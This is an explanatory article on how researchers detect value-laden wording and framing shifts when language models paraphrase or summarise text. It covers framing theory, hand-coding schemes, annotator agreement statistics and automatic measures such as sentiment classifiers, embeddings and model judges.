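# Measuring value-laden word choice in AI paraphrases and summaries

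## What counts as a value-laden change of wording

Value-laden words convey approval, disapproval or feeling along with facts. Journalists and editors choose such words constantly, and so do language models. When a model paraphrases an article, summarizes a report or rewrites slanted prose in neutral terms, it can keep the facts of the original but describe the people in it more harshly or more kindly. Communication scholars have long studied how texts do this, under the name of framing analysis. Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to model output to find out whether they can detect systematic changes of this kind.

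A model might reword the local newspaper sentence "The council closed the shelter after two complaints" as "The council shuttered the embattled shelter" or "The shelter was closed". The shelter is closed in all three. "Shuttered" makes the closure sound more final and a little harsher. "Embattled" implies that the shelter was involved in a conflict, which goes beyond the source unless two complaints count as a conflict. This version also omits the complaints, so readers don't learn why the council acted. "The shelter was closed" contains no loaded wording (a word chosen where a less judgmental one would name the same thing), but it omits both the council and its reason, so readers can't tell who was responsible.

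### What a word names and how it judges

The philosopher Gottlob Frege drew the underlying distinction in the 1890s. He held that "This dog howled the whole night" and "This cur howled the whole night" express the same thought, and that "cur" adds only what he called colouring. According to *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring* (Sander, 2019), he also treated the difference between "and" and "but", and between the active and the passive voice, as colouring. By that standard, "The shelter was closed by the council" would differ from the source's main clause only in colouring. Removing "by the council" would also remove the information about who closed the shelter.

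The philosopher Michael Dummett read Frege as saying that colouring consists of private mental images, which nobody could compare. Sander rejects this reading and holds that common usage fixes what "cur" conveys, whatever image it raises in any one person's mind. Measurement depends on Sander being roughly right about language, though not necessarily about Frege, because two annotators would have nothing to agree on if the judgment in a word were private.

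However, some words both describe and judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of "selfish". Calling an act selfish criticizes it and also implies that the person put herself ahead of others. "Embattled" is somewhat similar, since it colours the reader's view of the shelter and also reports a conflict. An annotator looking for an evaluative shift, a difference in evaluative language between a source and the model's version of it, will therefore find some word changes that alter both the judgment and the facts reported.

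### Sentiment, stance and framing

Sentiment is the overall positive or negative tone of a text, whatever the text is about. Stance is the position a text takes for or against a stated proposition. The two usually match in film reviews but often differ in political writing, because people who support a cause spend much of their time describing what is wrong. *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a protest, where negative sentiment can go with a supportive stance. A report that begins "Police beat marchers who had come to complain about poisoned water" is grim in tone, but few readers would take it for an attack on the marchers. "Calm returned to the square once officers had removed the crowd" is pleasant in tone but unfriendly to the protest. *What you say and how you say it* (Hartland, Braun and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that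 researchers measure sentiment and stance separately.

A lower sentiment score doesn't show whom a rewrite favours. In the shelter sentence, "shuttered" and "embattled" would probably both lower the score. But "shuttered" reflects badly on the council, if on anyone, while "embattled" might invite sympathy for the shelter or doubts about it.

Framing is presenting a matter so that one interpretation or judgment of it stands out. A text can do this in a neutral tone and without openly taking a side. For example, a report that opens with the traffic delays caused by a march frames the march as a nuisance. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgment, a remedy, or some combination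 of these. Much later work, including work on language models, builds on this definition. Entman's example is American foreign news during the cold war, which singled out certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned their aggression and commended US support for the other side.

A sentence can perform several of these functions, though many, such as "The shelter was closed", perform none. The phrase "after two complaints" gives a cause and perhaps hints at a judgment, since a reader may think that two is not many.

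Entman argues that what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes. He observes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news presented a choice between war now and sanctions now with war likely later. This frame left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. An analyst who only marked loaded adjectives in those stories would have missed this omission, which was the most important thing about the coverage. Entman also criticizes coders who count positive and negative statements as though each had equal weight, a practice that software has since made very easy. He cautions that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences anyone, because salience depends partly on what the audience already believes.

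### Same information or different information

*The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes the effects of two kinds of framing. One kind, equivalence framing, gives the same information in different wordings, such as "97% fat-free" and "3% fat". In the classic experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. A second group chose between the same programs described in terms of deaths, and only 22% took the certain option, which was now worded as "400 people will die".

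Emphasis framing stresses some true considerations over others. For example, one speaker might discuss a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech and another as a matter of public safety, giving their listeners different things to think about. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar object that this kind of framing manipulates the content of a message, and that the concept of framing now overlaps with ideas such as agenda-setting, priming and plain persuasion.

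Replacing "closed" with "shuttered" is close to equivalence framing, while dropping the complaints changes the emphasis. A model can do both in one short sentence, as in the first rewrite above, and evidence about one kind does not necessarily apply to the other. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) reports a review of framing experiments in political communication in which roughly nine in ten frames were emphasis frames. Most of that literature therefore does not test the single-word substitutions that a paraphrase tends to make.

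Wordings that seem equivalent can draw different answers. Druckman cites surveys from the mid-1970s in which 44 to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while only about 22% would "forbid" it. Most people would accept that the two verbs mean the same thing in practice. Logically equivalent wordings can also differ in what they reveal about the speaker. As Brugman explains, a politician who mentions the two-thirds of voters in favour of a policy, but not the third against it, gives listeners a clue to the politician's own view. "Shuttered" gives a similar clue, so when a model supplies the word, readers may attribute to the original author an attitude that the author never expressed.

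### What each task requires

Whether an evaluative shift is a fault depends on the instruction the model was given. A paraphrase should keep the author's judgments as well as the facts. *German4All* (2025), a dataset of German paraphrases at five levels of difficulty, makes this a scoring rule by instructing its model judge (a language model that labels or scores text in place of a human annotator) to pay particular attention to lost nuances and new interpretations.

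A summary has to select, and selection is half of Entman's definition of framing, so it is unreasonable to ask for a summary with no framing at all. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) propose that a summary of a news interview should be no more positive or negative than the original. This more modest standard is a sensible minimum, but it covers only tone. A summary of a council meeting could match the tone of the minutes exactly and still leave out every speaker who defended the shelter.

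Neutralization means rewriting a text to remove its loaded wording and the author's judgments while keeping its facts. People disagree about what neutrality requires.

In the reverse of the shelter example, the source reads "The council shuttered the embattled shelter" and the model returns "The council closed the shelter". As a paraphrase this is an error, because it drops the author's attitude. As a neutralization it largely succeeds, though "embattled" may have recorded a real dispute. As a summary it can't be graded without the rest of the article. If the article spends ten paragraphs on the dispute, the neutral version misrepresents the article, but if "embattled" was only decoration, little is lost. "The shelter was closed", offered as a neutralization of the original newspaper sentence, fails because that sentence had no loaded wording to remove and the new version omits two facts.

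### Direction and baseline

A directional shift is an evaluative shift that leans the same way on average over many texts. A single harsh synonym is weak evidence of one, because a model may use harsher wording in one sentence and milder wording in the next, and the effects may cancel over a thousand texts. A count of changes that ignores their direction cannot reveal a directional shift.

Alessa and colleagues had models summarize 1,000 broadcast interviews from NPR and CNN, then used another model to label each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. With Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, 21.9% of summaries received a different label from their source, but the shifts were split almost evenly between the two directions. The separate shifts in their results add up to 11.6% of summaries moving toward positive and 10.3% toward negative, a net drift of 1.3 percentage points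 toward positive. Labelling errors could account for some of the shifts in both directions. A small net drift doesn't rule out bias either, since a model could describe one group of people more positively and another more negatively and still average out near zero.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how rewriting alters the certainty of claims. When two models rewrote texts repeatedly, texts that had become more certain than their source rarely went back. Texts that had become less certain were less stable, and they crossed to the more-certain side more often than the reverse. Certainty is a different quality from approval, but a directional shift in approval would show a similar imbalance.

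Measuring the direction of a change also requires a baseline, and researchers use three. The most obvious is the source text, as in the study of broadcast interviews. Comparing the output with the source shows that something changed, but some of the change may come from the task itself, since anyone who condenses an interview to a few sentences will alter its tone somewhat.

Comparing a model's version with one written by a person helps to separate the model's effect on wording from the effect of the task. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025), a benchmark of framing in news summaries, compares two summaries of the same article. The human summary reported that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while the model's summary included the phrase "a growing scandal". But people frame too, so a model that matches the human rate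 of framing may only be matching the habits of a particular newsroom.

Researchers can also give the model the same text twice with one detail changed. *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (2023) replaced Joe Biden's name with Donald Trump's throughout a news article and compared the two summaries. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) swapped gender in the care records of 617 older people in London, leaving out records that would make no sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Llama 3 treated the two versions alike. Google's Gemma wrote more negative summaries for men, describing their health problems more explicitly and more often playing down women's needs. Since councils allocate care by need, the gentler wording could lead to women receiving fewer services.

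Rickman also ran the sentiment tools on the paired records before any model had summarized them. One of the three tools gave significantly different scores to texts that differed only in gender, so he dropped it. This check takes little work and should be routine. However, the design would still miss a model that made every record more negative for men and women equally.

### Agreement between annotators

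All of these comparisons depend on a person or program judging which words are loaded, such as "shuttered" in place of "closed". Researchers write a coding scheme, which is a set of instructions for assigning categories to passages of text, and have at least two annotators apply it independently. They then calculate inter-annotator agreement, corrected for the matches expected by chance.

When a feature is rare, annotators can show high raw agreement by chance. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes a search for a feature that occurs in about 200 of 19,000 words. Two annotators who each marked 200 words, with none in common, would still agree on about 98% of the text. Loaded words are also rare in most news prose, so high raw agreement is weak evidence that annotators identified the same words as loaded.

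Kappa and alpha are the usual ways to correct for chance agreement. Kappa is (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae), where Ao is the observed share of agreement and Ae is the share expected by chance. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two coders, Meg and Owen, each label ten items 0 or 1. If 1 stands for "loaded", Meg marks two items as loaded and Owen marks four. They agree on one loaded item and five unloaded ones, which is six out of ten, or 60%.

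- For Cohen's version of kappa, the chance that both would choose "not loaded" is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the chance that both would choose "loaded" is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Expected agreement is therefore 0.56, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.09.
- Alpha pools all twenty labels, fourteen of them "not loaded" and six "loaded". Two labels drawn at random from the pool would differ with probability (2 × 14 × 6) / (20 × 19) = 0.442. Observed disagreement is 0.40, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442 = 0.095.

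Sixty per cent agreement is barely better than guessing. Alpha also works with more than two coders, missing labels and graded scales. On a graded scale, confusing "mildly negative" with "strongly negative" should count as a smaller error than confusing either with "positive".

By a convention that Artstein finds reasonable, agreement values above 0.8 count as reliable, though researchers sometimes accept somewhat lower ones. A single overall value can mislead, however. In one project he describes, four annotators rated the coherence of a computer character's replies and reached an alpha of 0.786 overall. Alpha was 0.794 for the replies that tried to answer the question, but only 0.097 for the evasive ones, which made up about half the data. The overall value stayed high because the annotators could tell the two kinds of reply apart, even though they barely agreed on how coherent the evasive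 ones were. Overall agreement on loaded wording could hide the same problem if annotators easily separate editorials from wire reports but disagree about the wording within the wire reports.

Annotators can agree on a label that is wrong. Two annotators who both thought the shelter should close, for example, might agree every time that "shuttered" is a neutral word. Artstein treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for correctness, and advises researchers to draw annotators from a well-defined population so that their shared assumptions are clear.

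## Coding evaluative language by hand

Annotators need to be told what to look for before they can agree on how to code a word such as "shuttered". Discourse analysts, who study language in whole texts, have developed several coding schemes. Annotators using Appraisal theory mark words that express feelings and assessments, while those analysing transitivity record who acts and whom the action affects. Others use an issue-frame codebook to sort passages by the aspect of an issue they discuss, such as its cost or its morality. The same rewrite can therefore show a large change under one scheme and none under another.

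### Appraisal theory

The linguists J. R. Martin and P. R. R. White published the standard account of Appraisal theory in 2005. They divide evaluative language into three systems:

- Attitude covers feelings and assessments. Its categories are affect, which is emotion ("scared", "grateful"), judgement, which assesses people and their conduct ("unfair", "brave"), and appreciation, which assesses things, performances and events ("boring", "excellent").
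- Engagement covers how a writer treats other views. "The report stated that" hands a claim to somebody else, "perhaps" leaves room for disagreement, and "not" and "but" reject what a reader might have thought.
- Graduation covers strength, as in "slightly foolish" and "very foolish". The difference can also lie in the choice of word, as between "startled" and "terrified".

Martin and White also separate explicit evaluation, which is stated openly, from implied evaluation, which readers infer from apparently neutral facts. In *Optimising transparency, reliability and replicability*, Fuoli and Hommerberg (2015) give the example of an oil company that tells its shareholders it is reviewing how it rewards staff, to encourage better risk management. The statement is factual, but a company that has just lost the public's trust is probably also praising itself. They left implied evaluation out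 of their coding because they found it extremely difficult to identify reliably. That is sensible for a study of shareholder letters, but it is a bigger drawback in a study of paraphrases, where a model can change the implied judgment just by dropping a fact.

*Enhanced Evaluative Language Annotation through Refined Theoretical Framework and Workflow* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes groundwork for an international standard. To apply the theory to a passage, annotators mark the evaluative words, identify who is evaluating what, choose a category and subcategory, and record whether the evaluation is positive or negative. They mark as few words as possible but must include any negation, so they would mark the whole of "does not yield definitive clues".

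Even finding the evaluative words takes judgment, because no list of them could be complete. "Thin" and "light" are plain descriptions in most texts, but Fuoli (2018) points out in *A stepwise method for annotating APPRAISAL* that they are praise in an iPod advertisement. Annotators must also decide where an expression starts and stops. Fuoli shows that one corporate sentence about "competitive advantages" and high standards of "ethics, safety, and corporate citizenship" could yield one to five items, depending on how the annotator divides it. This matters a lot when comparing a model's output with its source, because turning a compact phrase into a list may raise the count of evaluative items without making the text more flattering.

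The most persistent difficulty is telling judgement from appreciation. Zeng and colleagues code evaluations of people and organizations as judgement, and evaluations of natural things as appreciation. For something people have made or done, the annotator checks whether the evaluation still makes sense when applied to the people responsible. Calling information "fabricated" counts as judgement because somebody fabricated it. Calling defences against a virus "important" counts as appreciation because it doesn't mean that their developers are important.

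### Who does what to whom

Transitivity analysis comes from the linguist Michael Halliday's account of grammar. Semioticon's *Lecture 4 representation of social action* (2023) explains it as asking who does what to whom. An annotator divides each clause into a process (usually the verb), the participant who carries it out, the participant it affects, and the circumstances, such as time, place or cause.

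Writers can report the same event with the responsible party more or less visible:

- "Officers struck several marchers" puts the officers first, as the ones acting.
- "Several marchers were struck by officers" moves them to the end.
- "Several marchers were struck" leaves them out.
- "The violence left several marchers hurt" turns the act into a noun, with no grammatical need for anyone to have done it.

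*Event-Construal in Press Reports of Violence in Political Protests* (Hart, 2013) reviews earlier studies of news about civil disorder, which found systematic differences between newspapers. The right-wing press especially tended to present protesters as the perpetrators of violence and the police as defenders of order.

Hart also responds to a long-standing criticism, that analysts often assume readers don't think of an agent the sentence leaves out, without showing how they know this. His answer draws on a theory from cognitive linguistics about the mental picture each grammatical form invites. The criticism is still fair, because someone who has just read that the council met on Tuesday can easily work out who closed the shelter. Transitivity coding can show that a model removes agents more often than its sources do, but not that readers then assign less blame.

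### Issue-frame codebooks

Political scientists usually code framing at a larger scale. Traditionally they wrote a new list of frames for each issue, so they could not compare the framing of, for example, the death penalty and immigration. *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2014) introduced the Policy Frames Codebook, which has fourteen general categories and an "other". The categories include economics, capacity and resources, morality, fairness and equality, health and safety, quality of life, public opinion, and politics. Researchers can nest narrower frames inside them, so that the argument about innocent people on death row goes under fairness. Coders choose one primary frame for each article and highlight the passages that evoke any frame. They chose "other" as the primary frame for no more than 1.5% of stories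 on any of three issues, so the list seems reasonably complete.

The frame categories record the topic of an argument, not the side it takes. Boydstun and colleagues place "There is nothing immoral about gay marriage" and an appeal to the Bible against it under the same heading, morality. They code tone separately by asking whether an article would please or upset a chosen group, which for immigration was immigrants and their advocates. A model could therefore make an article far more hostile without changing any frame codes, and a researcher who skipped the tone code would miss the change.

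### The shelter sentence under each scheme

The source sentence was "The council closed the shelter after two complaints", and the two rewrites were "The council shuttered the embattled shelter" and "The shelter was closed". The table shows how each of the four changes in these rewrites would probably be coded. For Appraisal theory, it gives separate results for annotators who include implied evaluation and those who don't.

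| Change | Appraisal, explicit only | Appraisal, with implied | Transitivity | Policy Frames Codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Closed" becomes "shuttered" | Probably not | Yes | No | No |
| "Embattled" appears | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The complaints disappear | No | Perhaps | Yes, if annotators code circumstances | Probably not |
| The council disappears | No | Perhaps | Yes | No |

"Embattled" is the easiest of the four to find, but annotators could still disagree about its category. The word is a judgement of the people who run the shelter if the shelter is an organization, but looks more like appreciation if it is a building. "Shuttered" is harder to find because it differs from "closed" mainly in force. An annotator told to mark only explicit evaluation would probably pass over it. One who also looks for implied evaluation might record a mild criticism of the council, and might already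 have found one in the source's "two complaints".

Transitivity coding gives nearly the opposite results. It treats "closed" and "shuttered" alike, because in both sentences the council acts and the shelter undergoes the action, but it readily shows that "The shelter was closed" leaves out the agent.

The frame codebook would probably register none of the four. Coders might file all three versions under policy or quality of life. A coder could argue that the complaints are a public opinion cue, but the codebook reserves that category for general social attitudes, and two complaints are probably too few to show one. The codebook is meant to track debates over decades, so this isn't a defect. But a paraphrase can keep the same framing under this codebook while changing it under Entman's definition, which includes causes and moral judgments. A study of paraphrases would do best to combine Appraisal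 coding with a record of agents and circumstances, and to keep frame codes for summaries, which can omit whole lines of argument.

### How far annotators agree

The best-known test of Appraisal coding is a 2012 study by Jonathon Read and John Carroll, in which two annotators who knew the theory marked up newspaper book reviews. Read and Carroll measured agreement with the F-score (F1), which treats one annotator's marks as the standard and combines precision (the share of the other annotator's marks that are correct) with recall (the share of the standard's marks that the other annotator found). A score of 1 is perfect. The annotators scored 0.698 for finding evaluative expressions. For the categories of attitude, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues report in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) that the scores were 0.519 for affect, 0.586 for judgement and 0.567 for appreciation.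 These scores are lower partly because an expression that only one annotator noticed also lowers them. Read and Carroll found that the annotators disagreed less often about the type of evaluation than about whether there was any.

Zeng and colleagues had the same problem at first. Two graduate students new to this work coded eight news articles about COVID-19. Between them they marked 810 passages, but only 341 in common, and they gave the same full classification to 134 of those. One student had marked routine reporting verbs such as "reported" as evaluative, so the researchers wrote a rule against it. After further training and clearer rules, kappa for the subcategories rose from 0.360 to 0.794, just short of the target of 0.8.

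This is the most encouraging result for hand coding, but it may cover only the passages that both students marked. In the pilot, kappa for the full classification was 0.354. Kappa can't be higher than raw agreement, which would be only 17% (134 of 810) if every passage were counted, so the calculation must have covered just the 341 passages that both students marked. If the final figure was calculated the same way, it leaves out every passage that one student marked and the other missed. That matters for a study of rewrites, because one annotator may miss an added word, such as "embattled", that the other notices. Zeng and colleagues do report that match rates also improved.

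Frame coders also agree less about particular words than about whole articles. In *The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015), 19 undergraduates applied the codebook to thousands of American newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. Their agreement on which passages to highlight, measured with a version of alpha, ranged from 0.08 for same-sex marriage to 0.23 for smoking. The measure is harsh because it squares the length of any mismatch. If two students highlight the same phrase but start 50 characters apart, the penalty is 2,500. Agreement on an article's primary frame was much higher, and on immigration it improved from the project's first stage to its last.

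Card and colleagues report an alpha of 0.78 for the primary frame, the highest figure from that project. Pairs of students first coded 100 articles, with each student working alone. Where the two students disagreed, they and a new pair each settled on a frame through discussion, and the new pair could see the original choices. The researchers then compared the two pairs' results over all 100 articles, automatically counting an article as agreement if the first two students had agreed on it. The test shows that discussion leads different pairs to similar decisions on immigration articles, but the 0.78 isn't comparable with an alpha from people working alone.

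Imamovic and colleagues got much lower figures from a larger group. They trained 24 linguistics students in Appraisal theory for a semester and had them code 22 TED talks, two from each of eleven fields such as medicine, politics and art. Two students coded each talk. The students labelled whole sentences, so they didn't have to decide where an expression ends. A senior linguist labelled 440 sentences, 20 from each talk, and the researchers treated those labels as correct.

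The students' average alpha was 0.38 for whether a sentence is evaluative, 0.23 for affect, 0.20 for appreciation and 0.19 for judgement. Alpha for judgement ranged across fields from −0.04, slightly worse than chance, to 0.42. Since each field had its own students and only two talks, these differences probably come more from the students than from the fields.

The disagreements have several causes. One student labelled "And I remember we got really badly lost" as not evaluative, apparently through inattention. Two students disagreed about "I think it's been a weird 100 years" because "weird" usually describes people but here describes a period. When a speaker says that biologists get "furious" because there is "absolutely" no evidence of life beyond Earth, one student coded "furious" and the other coded "absolutely", so they may have disagreed only about which part of the sentence to label.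 The instructions also didn't say whether to code explicit evaluation, implied evaluation or both. None of the students was a native English speaker, and they had no chance to discuss their disagreements in pairs, so trained professionals would probably do better.

### Language models as coders

Imamovic and colleagues then gave the task to three open models: Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. All three are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may do better. The table gives average alpha across the eleven fields.

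| Who is compared | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and senior linguist | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen and senior linguist | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama and senior linguist | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral and senior linguist | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The models agreed with the linguist more closely than the students did on every category of attitude, but none of these figures would count as reliable by the usual standards. The study's F-scores look better, but the two highest are for the easiest question, whether a sentence is evaluative at all. Qwen scored 0.79 on this question in a small sample that the researchers used to test prompts. On the main data, it scored 0.69 for evaluative sentences, and fine-tuning (further training on part of the linguist's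 labels) raised this to 0.77.

Even 0.77 is only slightly higher than the score a program would get by calling every test sentence evaluative. The reported recall and accuracy imply that somewhat under 60% of the sentences were evaluative, so such a program would score about 0.73.

Qwen's average F-score across the three categories was 0.52 before fine-tuning and 0.30 afterwards, on a harder version of the task that allowed several labels per sentence. Judgement was the weakest category for all three models. They found only 16 to 22% of the sentences that the linguist had labelled as judgement, and often labelled these sentences as affect. This is the most serious weakness for a study of how models describe people. The researchers also allowed an "ambiguous" label, but there was no overlap in the sentences that received it, so it can't be used to set aside doubtful cases for a human to check.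 The coding instructions also had no column for positive or negative, so it is unclear whether the students or the models could reliably tell praise from blame.

Agreement with a single expert shows that a model can reproduce some of that person's decisions, but not that the decisions are right or that another expert would have made them. In the talks on entertainment, the students agreed with each other comparatively well but agreed poorly with the linguist. Imamovic and colleagues suggest that the students' shared decisions could be considered inaccurate, but the figures would be the same if the linguist's reading of those talks was unusual, and with one expert there is no way to tell. Read and Carroll's two annotators both knew the theory, and their agreement was still below 0.6 on each category, so a second expert might well have differed from the linguist on many sentences.

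A better test would use labels from several experts and measure whether the model differs from them more than they differ from one another. It would also have the same expert label some sentences twice, weeks apart. If experts often change their labels, a model that disagrees with them on those sentences isn't necessarily wrong.

### Error or difference between readers

Figures like these don't necessarily make the schemes unusable, although a count of judgements is hard to use as evidence about a model when two trained people can't agree on whether a sentence judges somebody. Card and colleagues argue that some disagreement is information. They try to reduce mistakes but keep differences of interpretation in their data, because the same article can evoke different frames for different readers.

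Read and Carroll have some of the best evidence that annotators can disagree without either being wrong. Their annotators disagreed about a sentence in which a character forgives a man for "abandoning" her. One thought the word described her feelings, and the other thought it criticised him. The researchers then showed 47 people thirty sentences containing forms of "abandon" and asked what each one conveyed. Agreement was low (kappa = 0.135), though clearly above chance. Native speakers who knew Appraisal theory agreed only slightly more (0.178). For a sentence about abandoning political reform, 43% chose a judgement of morality and 32% a judgement of reliability. Both readings are reasonable, and more training wouldn't make either wrong.

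But the reply doesn't account for disagreements caused by mistakes rather than interpretation, such as overlooking "badly" in "badly lost". The improvement Zeng and colleagues achieved also suggests that much early disagreement comes from vague instructions, since four rounds of training presumably didn't change how the students read in general. Removing disagreement this way has a drawback, however. Annotators who learn that organizations count as people will agree on how to label "embattled", but their agreement reflects the rule, so we learn little from it about what an ordinary reader would think of the shelter.

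Researchers who only want to detect evaluative shifts can avoid much of this disagreement. Most of the disagreement over "abandon" is about the category of criticism, and a researcher who wants to know whether a rewrite is harsher on the council doesn't need to separate affect from appreciation. Annotators may find it easier to agree on whether an evaluation is positive or negative. In the pilot by Zeng and colleagues, requiring them to match on this as well as on subcategory lowered overall kappa only from 0.360 to 0.354, although the drop within single categories was larger. Where readers disagree about implied evaluation, researchers can report the split, such as "seven readers in ten found the rewrite harsher", which is more accurate than a majority label.

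### How much agreement a small shift requires

Random coding errors make a real shift look smaller. Suppose annotators mark 80% of the sentences that contain loaded wording and wrongly mark 20% of those that don't. If a model raises the true share of loaded sentences by 5 percentage points, the annotators will record a rise of 5 × (0.80 − 0.20), or 3 points. If half the sentences are loaded and the annotators' errors are independent, two such annotators would have a kappa of 0.36, close to the students' agreement on whether a sentence is evaluative.

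A larger sample can make up for this. Under the same assumptions, the number of sentences needed is proportional to 1/kappa. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point rise at the usual 5% significance level, a study that compares separate samples would need about:

- 1,600 source sentences and 1,600 rewritten ones with perfect coding;
- 2,000 of each with a kappa of 0.8;
- 4,400 of each with a kappa of 0.36;
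- 9,800 of each with a kappa of 0.16.

Comparing each rewrite with its own source would usually reduce the number of sentences needed. Smaller shifts increase it quickly. The interview summaries that Alessa and colleagues studied had a net drift of 1.3 points, and detecting a shift of that size would take about fifteen times as many sentences as detecting a 5-point shift. Fuoli and Hommerberg's detailed coding took roughly an hour per thousand words. At that pace, one person would need about 175 hours to code 8,800 sentences of twenty words each. The level of agreement a study needs therefore depends on the size of the shift and the time available for coding. Detecting a 5-point shift by hand is practical with a kappa near 0.8 but not with one near 0.2.

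Comparing annotations of sources and rewrites assumes that annotators make the same errors on both. Fuoli and Hommerberg discuss the argument that a single annotator's bias can be harmless, because someone who marks too many judgements will do so throughout, but they rejected relying on one annotator for their own study. The bias may also differ between sources and rewrites. If annotators wrongly mark 5% of neutral sentences in the sources and 8% in the rewrites, perhaps because the model's polished style sounds promotional to them, they will report a shift of up to 3 percentage points where none exists. A larger sample would make the false result look more certain, and a high kappa wouldn't rule out this bias.

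Researchers can guard against this by mixing sources and rewrites, hiding which is which from the annotators, and reporting agreement separately for each. They can also plant known changes, for example by replacing "closed" with "shuttered" in a hundred sentences and making a hundred neutral substitutions elsewhere, then count how many of each the annotators mark.

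## Automatic measures and their errors

Coding thousands of sentences by hand takes weeks, so most studies of model output use a program to score each text. The usual choices are word lists, sentiment classifiers, stance scores from text embeddings, and model judges. A program can score a million sentences, which avoids small samples, but a larger sample doesn't correct errors that differ between sources and rewrites.

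### Word lists and sentiment classifiers

A word-list program counts the words in a text that its list marks as positive or negative, and usually divides by the length of the text. *Familiar Signal, New Context* (Ao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that investors use on earnings calls, which scores individual phrases as positive or negative. Anyone can inspect the list and reproduce the score exactly.

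The program's typical error is to ignore context. Fortune (2025) gives the example of "growth slowed less than expected", which is good news in negative words. Short rewrites are especially prone to error. Suppose a list includes "complaints" as a negative word but has no entry for "shuttered" or "embattled". "The council closed the shelter after two complaints" has one negative word in eight and scores −0.125. "The council shuttered the embattled shelter" is harsher but scores 0, so it is rated as milder.

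Many texts also contain no listed words. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) mentions an index of politically slanted phrases that matched nothing in 60% of English Wikipedia's articles on US politics. A score of zero can mean either that the article is balanced or that the index doesn't cover its subject.

A sentiment classifier is a model trained on texts labelled positive, neutral or negative. It gives a new text a probability for each label, and researchers often subtract the negative probability from the positive one to get a score between −1 and 1. Classifiers handle word order and negation better, but they respond to bad events as well as to harsh wording. "The shelter's founder died on Tuesday" will probably score as negative, although the wording is neutral. If a summary leaves the death out, its score rises even if every other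 word stays the same. Johnson and colleagues warn that sentiment analysis usually can't separate a neutral account of a death from a neutral subject described in negative language, so they recommend it only for carefully matched texts, such as an article and the sources it cites.

Classifiers trained on Wikipedia editors' corrections of slanted text have the advantage of responding to tone more directly than some other automatic measures. Outside Wikipedia, however, they may mostly measure how far a text departs from encyclopedic style. This is a serious drawback for AI paraphrases and summaries, because a model that writes like an encyclopedia could score as neutral while favouring one side.

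### Stance scores from text embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To build a stance score, a researcher collects statements for and against a proposition, such as "The shelter should stay open", averages the embeddings of each group, and subtracts the "against" average from the "for" average. The difference is a direction in the embedding space. A new text's score is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and that direction, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

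This procedure may produce a direction that doesn't represent stance. If the supporting statements come from a charity's press releases and the opposing ones from angry letters, the direction also runs from rough to polished prose. A model that only tidied the grammar would then appear to move every text toward keeping the shelter open. Negation can also cause errors, because "should stay open" and "should not stay open" share a topic and nearly all their words, so their embeddings may be close together. Researchers can test for both problems by scoring new statements of known stance from different kinds of writers, and by repeating the analysis with several embedding models.

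### Model judges

A model judge takes a prompt with a definition, a scale and a text, and outputs a number or a label. Unlike with the other instruments, researchers can pose a precise question, such as whether the wording expresses disapproval of the council. But the result depends on how they word the question and which model they use.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, tested 14 AI judges with pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is this response toxic?" and "Is this response non-toxic?" A consistent judge gives opposite answers to the two. The tests covered truthfulness, toxicity, grammar, and whether a reply gave usable help with a prohibited goal, with 300 to 1,000 items for each. Every judge gave contradictory answers on some items. The average contradiction rate was 5.7% for GPT-5-mini, the most consistent judge, 7 to 8% for the largest Llama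 and Qwen models, and over 50% for two small models. Size didn't guarantee consistency, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 gave contradictory answers on 71% of the toxicity items but only 4% of the grammar items.

Meta's Llama models also returned "yes" slightly more often than the average judge, and OpenAI's models slightly less often, mostly by one or two percentage points. Hwang and colleagues varied only negation and didn't ask about loaded wording, so their rates may not apply to it. Even so, an inconsistency rate of 5.7% is large compared with a drift of one or two percentage points.

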